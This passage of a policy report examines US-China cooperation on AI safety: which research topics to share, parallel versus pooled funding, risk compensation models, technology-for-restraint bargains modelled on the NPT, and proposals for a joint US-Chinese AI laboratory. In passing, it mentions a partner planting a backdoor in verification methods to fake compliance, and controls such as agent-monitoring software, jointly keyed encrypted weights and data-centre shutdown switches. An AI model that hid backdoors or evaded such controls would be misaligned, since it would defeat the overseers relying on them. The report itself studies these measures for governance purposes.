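As with incident notices, the two governments could share the remedy without revealing the flaw, by naming the protective standard to adopt. This would still carry some risk, because advice to abandon a particular system gives a clue to where the weakness lies. The December announcement had an advantage here because American agencies were already urging a general move to the newer standards.

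An AI declaration should therefore state what it leaves out. A form covering every dangerous capability would push both governments to file false returns within the first year, and the first leak would discredit the true entries as well. If the form explicitly excluded codebreaking and unrepaired software flaws, a government could fill it in honestly and still keep those secrets. The rival would have to accept a declaration that omits some of the offensive cyber abilities it fears most.

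## Funding safety research together or in parallel

Shared safety research is meant to make AI systems in both countries less dangerous without either country opening its laboratories to the other. A government that refuses to discuss codebreaking can still explain how it tests whether a chatbot would help someone make a chemical weapon. Sharing also eases the safety-performance trade-off, because using a ready-made test costs a laboratory less than developing one. The programme's designers have to choose its topics and decide whether to pool money and staff or work separately, who holds the results, and what to do with methods that make AI more capable as well as safer.

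### Which topics to share

A topic is suitable if both sides care about it and neither loses much by discussing it. Researchers examined each condition in 2025.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read them in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or the approach to governance that each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each subject.

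They found strong agreement on the risks of unreliable systems and of systems that give users too little information about how they work. Agreement was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, behaviour in unusual conditions and the difficulty of explaining a model's output, and weak only on privacy. Both countries also wanted to use AI to improve safety, for instance by finding software flaws, and they agreed moderately on testing models and on outside audits.

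The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities obscures a difference that would matter in joint work. American documents addressed how much AI would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. A think tank under China's industry ministry tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. A model could do well on the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a banned chemical and still give useful help to someone who asked indirectly.

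The American half of this evidence is now dated. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Agreement on a topic also doesn't show that it is safe to share, and Siddiqui and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't necessarily show where talks would be most valuable.

In the other study, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined the dangers of sharing. For four areas of research, they asked whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage. They relied on technical argument and historical precedent rather than experiments.

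| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much computing power a training run used | A partner hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Better suited |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country promotes rules that favour its own firms | Better suited |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety experiments | A partner uses it to build more capable systems | Harder |
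| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking skills | The test reveals secrets or ways to improve a model | Harder |

Verification did well because a method for confirming a claim about a model usually doesn't improve the model. Countries are also more likely to trust a method they developed together. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.

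Evaluations are harder because testers need techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. The risk varies between evaluations, because testing how often a model makes false statements reveals much less than testing whether it can break into a power grid.

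Reliability best meets both criteria, because the two countries already describe the problem in similar terms and can study it without involving military secrets. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) lists it among a few topics for official talks, together with cyberattacks and AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The other two risks could cause greater disasters but are much harder to discuss openly. A programme could therefore start with shared reliability tests and, for the other two, at first discuss only how each side organises its testing.

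### Parallel work or a common budget

Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would take the precautions it considers in its own interest, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange methods of detecting dangerous capabilities and warnings about new threats. American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer, while Chinese officials have more experience of regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models.

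Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't expect the two governments to trust each other, but he argues that technical conversations often show whether officials who claim to take a risk seriously have done any work on it. This evidence could reduce racing, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume that it takes none. But a well-informed delegation might still represent a government that has decided to hurry.

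MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose a version of the parallel approach in which specialists from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly to compare their methods of testing and control. The specialists would not negotiate or discuss export controls, limits on open-source models or Chinese access to American models. Each delegation would need senior officials as well as technical experts. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 talks in Geneva drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly foreign policy officials.

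Even well-matched delegations can achieve little if nobody at home can use what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from national leaders leads to practical cooperation only if each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step.

Pooled funding would go further, with the two governments paying into one budget and their researchers working on the same experiments. Researchers who work side by side learn things they would miss in an exchange of reports. A government that lost interest would also have to withdraw its money openly. A common budget could pay for experiments that need more computing power than most universities can afford. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international research cluster for this purpose, comparing it to the physics laboratory CERN and the International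 Space Station.

But joint projects can be slow. The ITER fusion reactor, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. Safety work delayed that long would come too late for AI models, which developers replace every few months. Domestic law can also block a common budget. Since 2011 the US Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China without specific approval. And a government that receives a contribution to safety work it would have paid for anyway can spend the savings on making its systems more powerful.

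No joint American-Chinese fund for AI safety research appears to exist. Public accounts of the September 2026 summit mention a dialogue and an incident channel but no research budget. Cooperation between the two countries' researchers has mostly taken the form of staff time and travel. In March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum, a US-based organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for frontier AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* concludes that such research has continued despite a political freeze in which the governments coordinate on neither regulation nor standards. In an earlier series of US-China dialogues involving CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, each side issued its own reports, including some on terminology. Both countries also took part in a scientific review of AI safety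 that Britain organised with 30 countries.

The closest precedent for a shared budget is the joint Clean Energy Research Center that the United States and China announced in 2009. They planned to fund it with at least $150 million in public and private money over five years, half from each country. Each country's money paid for its own researchers, so this was parallel research with matched budgets. The two governments renewed it in 2014. They could fund AI safety research in the same way, each spending an agreed sum at home on agreed topics and then comparing results. Neither would have to send money to its rival, and each could count the tests and papers the other produced.

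The United States could also act alone. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests that it pay for security work that benefits everyone, such as fixing flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese companies use much of the same software, so the fixes would protect them without giving them access to an American model. Such spending might show that the United States isn't racing recklessly, but neither government would learn anything from it about the other's laboratories.

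Joint work is most clearly justified for verification equipment, because neither country would rely on a device that only the other had built and examined. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. They could compare their instruments on the same explosion without merging laboratories or budgets. American and Chinese engineers could similarly attach their own power meters to the same computer cluster and investigate any differences in the readings.

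### Who holds the results

Researchers on a joint project take home what they learn, so the two sides need to agree on ownership and secrecy before they start. The energy centre's partners drew up plans for dividing the rights to inventions. For AI safety, secrecy matters more than patents, and who should hold a result depends on what kind of result it is.

Both sides can publish general methods, such as a procedure for checking whether a test gives consistent scores. Outsiders can then find mistakes or sabotage, and developers in other countries can use the methods. Test questions should stay with whoever wrote them, because training a model on them raises its score but may not make it safer. Early trials suggest that a model can be tested inside a secure computing environment that keeps the questions private.

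Suppose both governments want to know whether a model helps untrained people plan dangerous work in a biology laboratory. They could agree on the number of volunteers, a comparison group without AI, and how experts will score the plans. Each would run the study at home with its own questions and keep the answers secret. They could then report how much the model helped without saying what it helped with. Neither side could fully check the other's figures, but a large difference between two studies of the same open model would show that at least one of the methods needed improvement.

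Findings about a particular model's weaknesses could follow the same rule as incident reports, with the details withheld until the developer has fixed the problem. Unless the two governments set a deadline, companies will be tempted to keep embarrassing results secret indefinitely.

### Methods that also make AI more capable

Some safety methods also make a model more useful. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the think tank RAND, gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the model follow Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking skills can provide material for training a model to hack better. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would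 be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but nobody can measure safety and capability precisely enough to apply it as a formula. It also ignores which country gains. Sharing a technique for making models more capable narrows the gap between two countries if only the leader knows it, but a common safety standard based on knowledge both already have leaves the gap unchanged.

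Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques eventually. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress at the leading laboratories became much faster. This argument is stronger now than in January 2025, because American and Chinese developers report that their models speed up their research.

Before each exchange, reviewers who understand both safety and capability research could ask how a capable laboratory with no interest in safety would use the method. If the answer worried them, they could share the finding and withhold the technique, or discuss only the general approach to testing. RAND is more cautious and considers it safer to avoid technical matters altogether, preferring subjects such as risk management, warning thresholds and incident reporting. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since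 all three of China's AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it. Talks on these subjects leak less, but they don't give engineers new tests or safeguards, so they are better for starting a programme than for running one for years.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without a secret code, and shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

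The United States did not share the locks with China or Pakistan. RAND argues that circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing, but that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered it. American officials also worried that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, which could raise the overall risk. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had nonetheless secretly spent almost $100 million on making Pakistan's nuclear weapons more secure.

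RAND concludes that American and Chinese AI experts should build relationships now, even if their first meetings only restate points of agreement, because cooperation in a later emergency may depend on those relationships. The advice is sensible and inexpensive to follow, but three countries (Russia, China and Pakistan) are too few to show how much earlier contact mattered. US relations with the three also differed in many other ways.

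AI safety is usually harder to separate from the technology it protects. Engineers could add an early lock to a finished weapon, but developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests through much the same training that makes it useful. The nearest AI equivalents to those locks are controls placed around a model, such as software that monitors an agent or a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. Both governments want to keep criminals from stealing a powerful model, but a shared standard for protecting weights would also make it harder for each country's spies to steal the other's models, so intelligence agencies may object to it.

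### How safer technology can lead to more risk

The American worry about Pakistan concerns risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes that could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". More dependable AI is more likely to be used in weapons and critical infrastructure, where its remaining faults can do the most harm.

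An example with invented numbers shows how this could cancel the benefit of shared research. Suppose an army deploys a risky AI system ten times a year, and each deployment independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Now suppose a shared safety method halves the chance of disaster per deployment to 1%.

| Deployments a year at 1% danger | Chance of at least one disaster |
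|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 30 | 26% |

If the shared method halves the risk of each deployment, and the army doubles its deployments because the system is safer, the yearly risk returns to its original level. Tripling them would raise the yearly risk above that level.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled why a state might respond in this way. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may move up a level in every period. It can wait or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it least. Waiting has some value because a state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely. A disaster lowers both states'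 payoffs by 1, losing lowers a state's payoff by an amount equal to enmity, and winning leaves its payoff unchanged.

In one example, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period. Deploying a version one level below a state's limit carries a 5% chance of disaster. An attempt achieves nothing 50% of the time with a level 1 version and 5% of the time with a level 2 version. The results below follow from the model's equations when the chance of disaster from each side's most powerful version falls from 22% to 16%.

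| Enmity | Overall risk of disaster at 22% danger | Overall risk of disaster at 16% danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 17% |

At an enmity of 0.3 and a danger of 22%, both states hold back. If the laggard catches up before anyone has mastered the technology, they deploy only the weaker and safer version. Once the danger falls to 16%, neither can risk waiting, and both deploy the most powerful version they have. The improvement in safety more than quadruples the overall risk. Even cutting the danger to 5% would leave the overall risk slightly higher than it was at 22%.

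At an enmity of 0.6, both states already deploy their most powerful versions when the danger is 22%, so safer technology cannot make them less restrained and only lowers the risk. The lower row also shows that, at a danger of 22%, reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the overall risk by 20 percentage points, whereas the improvement in safety cuts it by only 7.

These figures describe the safest outcome that the two states could sustain, and real rivals might do worse. The result held in several variants of the model, including one in which no level of knowledge is completely safe and another with more than two competitors. But the model assumes that each state knows how dangerous its technology is and responds to small changes in that danger. Governments rarely know the danger so precisely, and a modest improvement in safety might not affect their plans.

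Evidence from other technologies suggests that when something is made safer, people often offset only part of the gain by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the lives the equipment saved. Later studies of seatbelt laws have mostly found a much smaller offsetting effect. The effect could be stronger between competing states because, unlike drivers, they face rivals who gain from their caution.

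Stafford and colleagues also find in their model that helping a laggard catch up, usually a cause for worry, can make the race safer. This can happen when enmity is high and the laggard would otherwise gamble on inferior technology that still has a good chance of winning. After catching up, it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. A leak that reduces the leader's advantage may therefore reduce the danger to both, although few American officials would accept such a loss on the basis of a model.

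### When shared safety work still lowers the total risk

Shared safety research lowers total risk if the drop in danger per use outweighs the growth in use. If the danger of each use halves, for example, the number of deployments must less than double. Failures in the new uses must also be no more harmful on average than failures in the old ones, since one failure in a nuclear warning system could do more harm than thousands in customer service.

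Safety research is most promising where rivals already use the technology without much restraint. The warning in the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* applies only when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. American and Chinese companies already release powerful agents as fast as they can build them, so better tests for those agents will probably reduce the danger. Fully autonomous weapons are a harder case, because armies have held back partly from fear that a machine might kill civilians or start a war by mistake. Reliability is among the easiest topics to share without leaking secrets, but a small gain in it could persuade armies to deploy these weapons while serious faults remain. Joint work on reliability should therefore concentrate on civilian systems.

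Making AI safer can lead governments to deploy it in more dangerous ways, and fixed restrictions on use can prevent this. If both governments keep to their 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, more reliable AI will not lead them to automate the decision to use these weapons. A restriction that binds both sides goes beyond a confidence-building measure, but each government can also adopt one on its own. It could rule, for example, that a good test result alone never authorises a new military use.

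The size and type of safety improvement matter too. Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider holding back small safety improvements to the most powerful weapons until they can make those weapons much safer. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version to give states a reason to choose it. Tests are less likely to backfire than fixes, because a test may reveal that a system is more dangerous than its owner believed. Repairs to widely used software are safer still, because they limit the damage whichever country's system goes wrong.

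Safety research helps only if laboratories use it. Since even a free test takes time to run, the two sides should share working software wherever they can and pay for the staff to install it. They could also report where they use the tested systems, along with the test results. If a system passed a shared reliability test in spring and was running hospitals and air defences by autumn, both governments would have reason to check whether the risks from these new uses had cancelled out the gain in safety.

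## Trading technology for restraint, up to a joint laboratory

Shared tests and safeguards leave both countries free to build whatever they like. A leader could go further and offer technology that the laggard wants for its own sake, if the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research. This exchange is more than a confidence-building measure because it bans one side from developing something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines when two rivals would keep to such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not build bombs with it.

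### How the bargain enforces itself

Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and Trager model two states competing over many periods, so each can punish the other for breaking a promise. In each period, a state decides whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause a failure that harms both. Most discoveries are ordinary advances that are immediately useful, but any discovery at the frontier may be the breakthrough, which they call transformative AI. Nobody knows in advance how far away it is. The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other loses.

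Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the breakthrough for itself. If either side breaks the deal, both resume racing permanently.

The leader is guaranteed to win. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and it avoids the leader's mistakes because the leader shares only what it has already tried. Both suffer fewer failures because only one state is experimenting. No outside authority has to enforce the bargain, because a leader that stopped sharing would face a rival still close enough to compete.

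### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

In Stafford and Trager's main example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Research costs 1 per period. An ordinary advance is worth 0.9 per period, which the two states split if both have it. Failures in each state's research cause both states an average loss of 0.25 per period. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Both states value each period 5% less than the one before.

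The payoffs in the table follow from the model's equations. They leave out the value of the knowledge each side already has, which doesn't depend on its choice. The leader's payoffs apply just after a discovery, when it has to decide whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's payoff if it keeps / breaks the deal | Leader's payoff if it keeps / breaks the deal | Who breaks it |
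|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 / 1.7 | 26.8 / 23.7 | Laggard |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 / −4.7 | 26.8 / 26.0 | Neither |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 / −8.2 | 26.8 / 27.3 | Leader |

Both sides keep their word only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. At a gap of 3 or more, the laggard would gladly accept the deal, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it prefers to keep its discoveries.

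Lower stakes prevent agreement in this example. If the loser's payoff falls by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at every gap, but the leader has little reason left to avoid a race. Even at a gap of 1, the leader gets 27.9 by withholding a discovery and 26.8 by sharing it, so it breaks the deal.

The result also depends on the value of ordinary advances. If each is worth 1.05 per period instead of 0.9, there is again no gap at which both sides keep the deal, because withholding a discovery becomes too profitable. If ordinary advances are worth very little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even without a deal. AI is probably closer to the high-value case, since companies earn large sums from AI models that are far from a final breakthrough. It is also unclear whether the gap between the United States and China is one at which both would keep the deal,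 because the model measures the gap in discoveries and nobody knows how many discoveries make up a lag of three to eight months.

### Why cash payments can unravel

In a simpler deal, the leader would pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can fail too, because the leader moves further ahead while paying.

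Suppose the laggard would give up anyway once the gap reached 5. The leader would then stop paying. At a gap of 4, the laggard knows the next discovery may end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at 3. The same reasoning applies at 2 and at 1, so the two sides never make the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant, which preserves the laggard's threat to resume racing.

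Stafford and Trager find that cash deals break down mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is a long way off. Under other conditions cash deals and technology deals both work, and sometimes only cash does. A growing gap between the rivals also has an advantage, because an unexpected quarrel is less likely to restart a race that the laggard has no hope of winning.

The leader could also let the laggard use its models over the internet without explaining how they work. This would probably have the same weakness as cash. After relying on an American service for three years, the laggard would have learned little about building its own, and the United States could switch the service off.

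### How much monitoring the bargain needs

Stafford and Trager tested two forms of cheating. In one, the laggard does research in secret. Openly using its findings would expose it, as would an accident. Under some conditions the laggard still gains from secret research, so the leader refuses the deal from the start. The laggard does not gain if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time or if failures are frequent or damaging.

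In the other, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. This can work, but bad luck can end it. A leader that has found nothing new for a long time may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

In each test, only one side's actions are hidden, whereas in a real agreement both sides would have something to hide. Stafford and Trager also suggest that a leader can usually conceal its gains only by not profiting from them. The cryptographic weaknesses that American companies found in 2026 are a counterexample, because an intelligence agency could profit from such a discovery without anyone selling a product. An AI agreement would do better to use a rule that both sides can check, such as handing over every model a fixed number of months after its first use. Even then, the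 leader could hide a model it used only internally.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the closest historical case of trading technology for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article IV commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

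The negotiations fit the model fairly well. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Other countries objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without. In 1958 American intelligence had judged several of these countries capable of building a bomb within ten years. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers added the guarantees on civil technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. In Stafford and Trager's view, the countries without the bomb were close enough to building one that it was worth offering them civil technology, but most were not so close that they refused the offer. India, which was closer than most, refused and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

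Scholars disagree about whether the treaty was a trade. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and that it also shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to persuade those countries to sign. Both accounts can be right, because a promise that meant little to the United States could still have mattered to other countries. But sharing technology with countries outside the treaty weakened the incentive to join. The trade became clearer after India's nuclear test, when most suppliers began to require recipients to belong to a non-proliferation agreement. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that the prospect of civil nuclear technology had persuaded some countries to join.

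The more serious criticism is that civil nuclear aid helped spread the ability to build weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the regime has done more harm than good. Studies by Matthew Kroenig, Matthew Fuhrmann, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow suggest that countries receiving nuclear assistance are more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Some may have asked for help because they already wanted a bomb, so the link does not prove that aid was the cause. Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

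The critics object to the feature that, in the model, holds the bargain together. Civil technology brings a country closer to a bomb, and the country's ability to build one gives the nuclear powers a reason to keep their side of the deal. A UN report in 2004 counted at least 40 countries with the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. Only nine countries have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since several of the capable countries rely on American protection. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

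An AI version would need a similar line between what the leader shares and what the laggard gives up, but it would be hard to draw because the same model may write business software and help design its successor. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of notes from the research organisation Forethought, includes a proposal to limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, but expresses doubt that this is technically feasible. If it isn't, the laggard would have to give up many ordinary benefits too, and the older technology it received might not make up for them.

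American companies, not the government, own most of the technology the United States would have to share. China also has less reason to accept restraints in exchange for it if Chinese developers already learn from American models through distillation. The United States already gets some Chinese technology without a trade, through open-weight models.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes trading chips instead of discoveries. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the United States and its allies would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with an international agency's safeguards. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a buyer could not stockpile them and then leave the agreement. This gives the sellers lasting leverage. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, however, it also removes the laggard's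 leverage over the leader, because a country that needs the sellers' chips to race can't threaten to race when the sellers stop delivering. Belfield expects critics to call the scheme as unfair as the NPT, and answers that it would at least give China a way out of export controls.

### The proposal for a joint laboratory

In all these trades, the leader keeps the breakthrough or the means of reaching it, which Beijing would dislike. A joint laboratory would give both countries the breakthrough at the same time.

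Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, describe a laboratory with four main features:

- It would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.
- Both governments would channel their AI investments into it, until it had more computing power than anyone else in the world.
- It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.
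- The two countries would split the computing power for inference (running finished models) about equally.

An earlier essay by Goldstein and Salib (2025), *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, also proposes a chief executive from each country, equal control of the company, and an equal split of the tax revenue from its profits.

The best argument for the laboratory is that models are easy to copy. A country that falls behind in missiles needs years to build more, but one that falls behind in AI could catch up in an afternoon if the leader sent it the model file. The leader would lose its advantage but could keep using the model. Disarmament would require giving up far more, including the medicine, science and economic growth that the same models could provide. If both countries always have the best model, neither can gain a decisive lead from it, and neither has a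 reason to attack to stop the other from pulling ahead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three competing laboratories, provides some support for this reasoning. In the model, removing the contest for leadership closes, on average, 65% of the gap between racing and coordinated development, or 44% under a different assumption about how likely the laboratories are to race at full speed. The laboratories also have more incentive to coordinate if every finding reaches all of them at once. However, the model is about commercial competitors, and a merger of one American and one Chinese company would leave out many others.

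Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who is half a mile from the finish while the opponent is still at the start may reasonably run, but two runners who are level should agree to cancel the race. The argument is therefore strongest when the sides are level, but many American officials believe their country is ahead. They also claim that extra effort is worth least when the sides are level, which conflicts with race models in which small leads are decisive. A close race makes a truce more valuable to both sides, but it may also increase the temptation to break it.

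### Secret projects and rival companies

Goldstein and Salib recognise that either country might develop a better model in secret and share an inferior one. They answer that the joint laboratory must remain the best in the world, and that any project able to beat it would need a conspicuously large computing site. Inspectors would have to watch only the laboratories that might overtake the joint one. They cite New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, as evidence that such transparency is possible. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

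The laboratory would also make cheating easier. Each country would have a complete copy of the best model and employ people who had helped build it. A secret team could start from that model and would need only a modest improvement, perhaps a better algorithm, which data-centre inspectors would probably miss.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long such a deal can last. Restraint holds only while each country has time to discover and match a secret advance before it becomes decisive. For example, if a four-month lead would be decisive and the other side needed two months to discover the project and three to match it, the deal would fail. If the other side could match it in one month, the deal could hold. A joint laboratory might shorten the response time, since both countries would have skilled staff and the same starting point.

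A secret project would also have nobody to copy. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the spread of the leader's ideas, and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. Progress at the frontier could be slow without another developer's ideas to draw on, though less so if the stolen model could do much of the research itself.

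Open competition might be the more immediate threat to the laboratory's lead. If OpenAI joined, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with the laboratory from the United States. Beijing would have trouble telling an independent American success from a breach of the agreement. Washington would have to bring its other leading companies into the project or limit what they could build, which would mean banning development at home.

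### Who controls the weights and the chips

Giving each country a full copy of the weights guarantees that neither can cut the other off from the model. But either government could then retrain its copy for cyberattacks or autonomous weapons without the other's consent. Each would also have to worry that the other country's researchers had hidden a flaw in the base model.

Joint control would reduce the danger of misuse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argued that competitors feel less pressure to race if they can easily share control of a single system. The laboratory could encrypt the weights so that nobody could run the model without keys from both governments. But each government could then shut down the model that the other's hospitals, banks and armed forces used, and would be most tempted to do so in a crisis. No government is likely to depend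 on such a model for its defence. It would keep a national model in reserve, which could become the secret project that the laboratory was supposed to make unnecessary.

Computing power is harder to share than model weights, and without equal computing power the two countries could not make equal use of the same models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American total in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the Chinese total at 231,000. An equal split would give each country 655,000. The United States would have to hand over about 39% of its computing power, and China's would nearly triple. The split would also overturn the American export controls, which are meant to prevent China from acquiring this kind of capacity. The two countries could instead divide only newly built capacity, which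 would be easier to accept but would leave the imbalance in place for years.

### Concentrated power and domestic politics

A laboratory with the largest stock of chips and the support of both superpowers would have enormous power over everyone else. Goldstein and Salib explain how Washington and Beijing would share the benefits, but they do not give other countries a vote. According to a note in Forethought's series, there is a risk that the first project to build AI with general human abilities could grow into a world government without anyone planning it. Ending competition would also leave fewer independent teams to notice a dangerous mistake in the shared model.

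Politics in both countries has moved away from the idea since Goldstein and Salib published it. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reported that American officials were using export controls to decide who could use the best American models, while China was moving to keep its most capable models closed. Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing surveillance, and two committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating the risks of Chinese models. Yet Chinese open models made up more than a third of American companies' use through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. Businesses in the two countries already share a lot of technology, but that has not made their governments willing to own a laboratory together.

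Belfield calls a joint US-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", because the risks of espionage and theft are too high. Scientific projects that rivals have built together, such as the International Space Station, had no comparable military uses. Belfield's objection is strongest for work at the frontier and weaker for a small laboratory that never held either country's best model. Such a laboratory, however, would not create the parity that Goldstein and Salib want.

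### Laboratories that leave out one or both great powers

In most detailed plans for an international laboratory, the members already trust each other more than rival powers do. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter jet programme. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar coalition with more rights for outsiders. Abecassis and colleagues would exclude both superpowers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) instead proposes a single facility for the world's most advanced AI research.

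| Proposal | Members | What happens to countries outside |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | United States, allies and companies | Possible agreements with adversaries at a late stage |
| Forethought | United States with 52% of votes, eight allied founders and later investors | Model access and a share of equity if they stop frontier training |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers without the United States or China | The superpowers continue as before |
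| MAGIC | A multinational consortium | A worldwide ban on development above a computing threshold |

Belfield judges that an allied project would be more legitimate, safer and more peaceful than either a purely American project or private development, but less feasible. It might ease the race among American companies by combining their largest training runs, but China would face a rival with more money, chips and allies than before. A larger lead over China could give the coalition time for safety work, but only if its members used it that way and China did not respond by taking more risks.

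Forethought tries to soften this by inviting China to buy in after the founders. The founders would divide encrypted parts of the weights among themselves, and their leaders would all have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These arrangements mainly restrain the United States. The voting rules give China very little power. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other founders 15%, for a total of 67%, so China could buy the entire 23% set aside for later investors and still be unable to block any decision.

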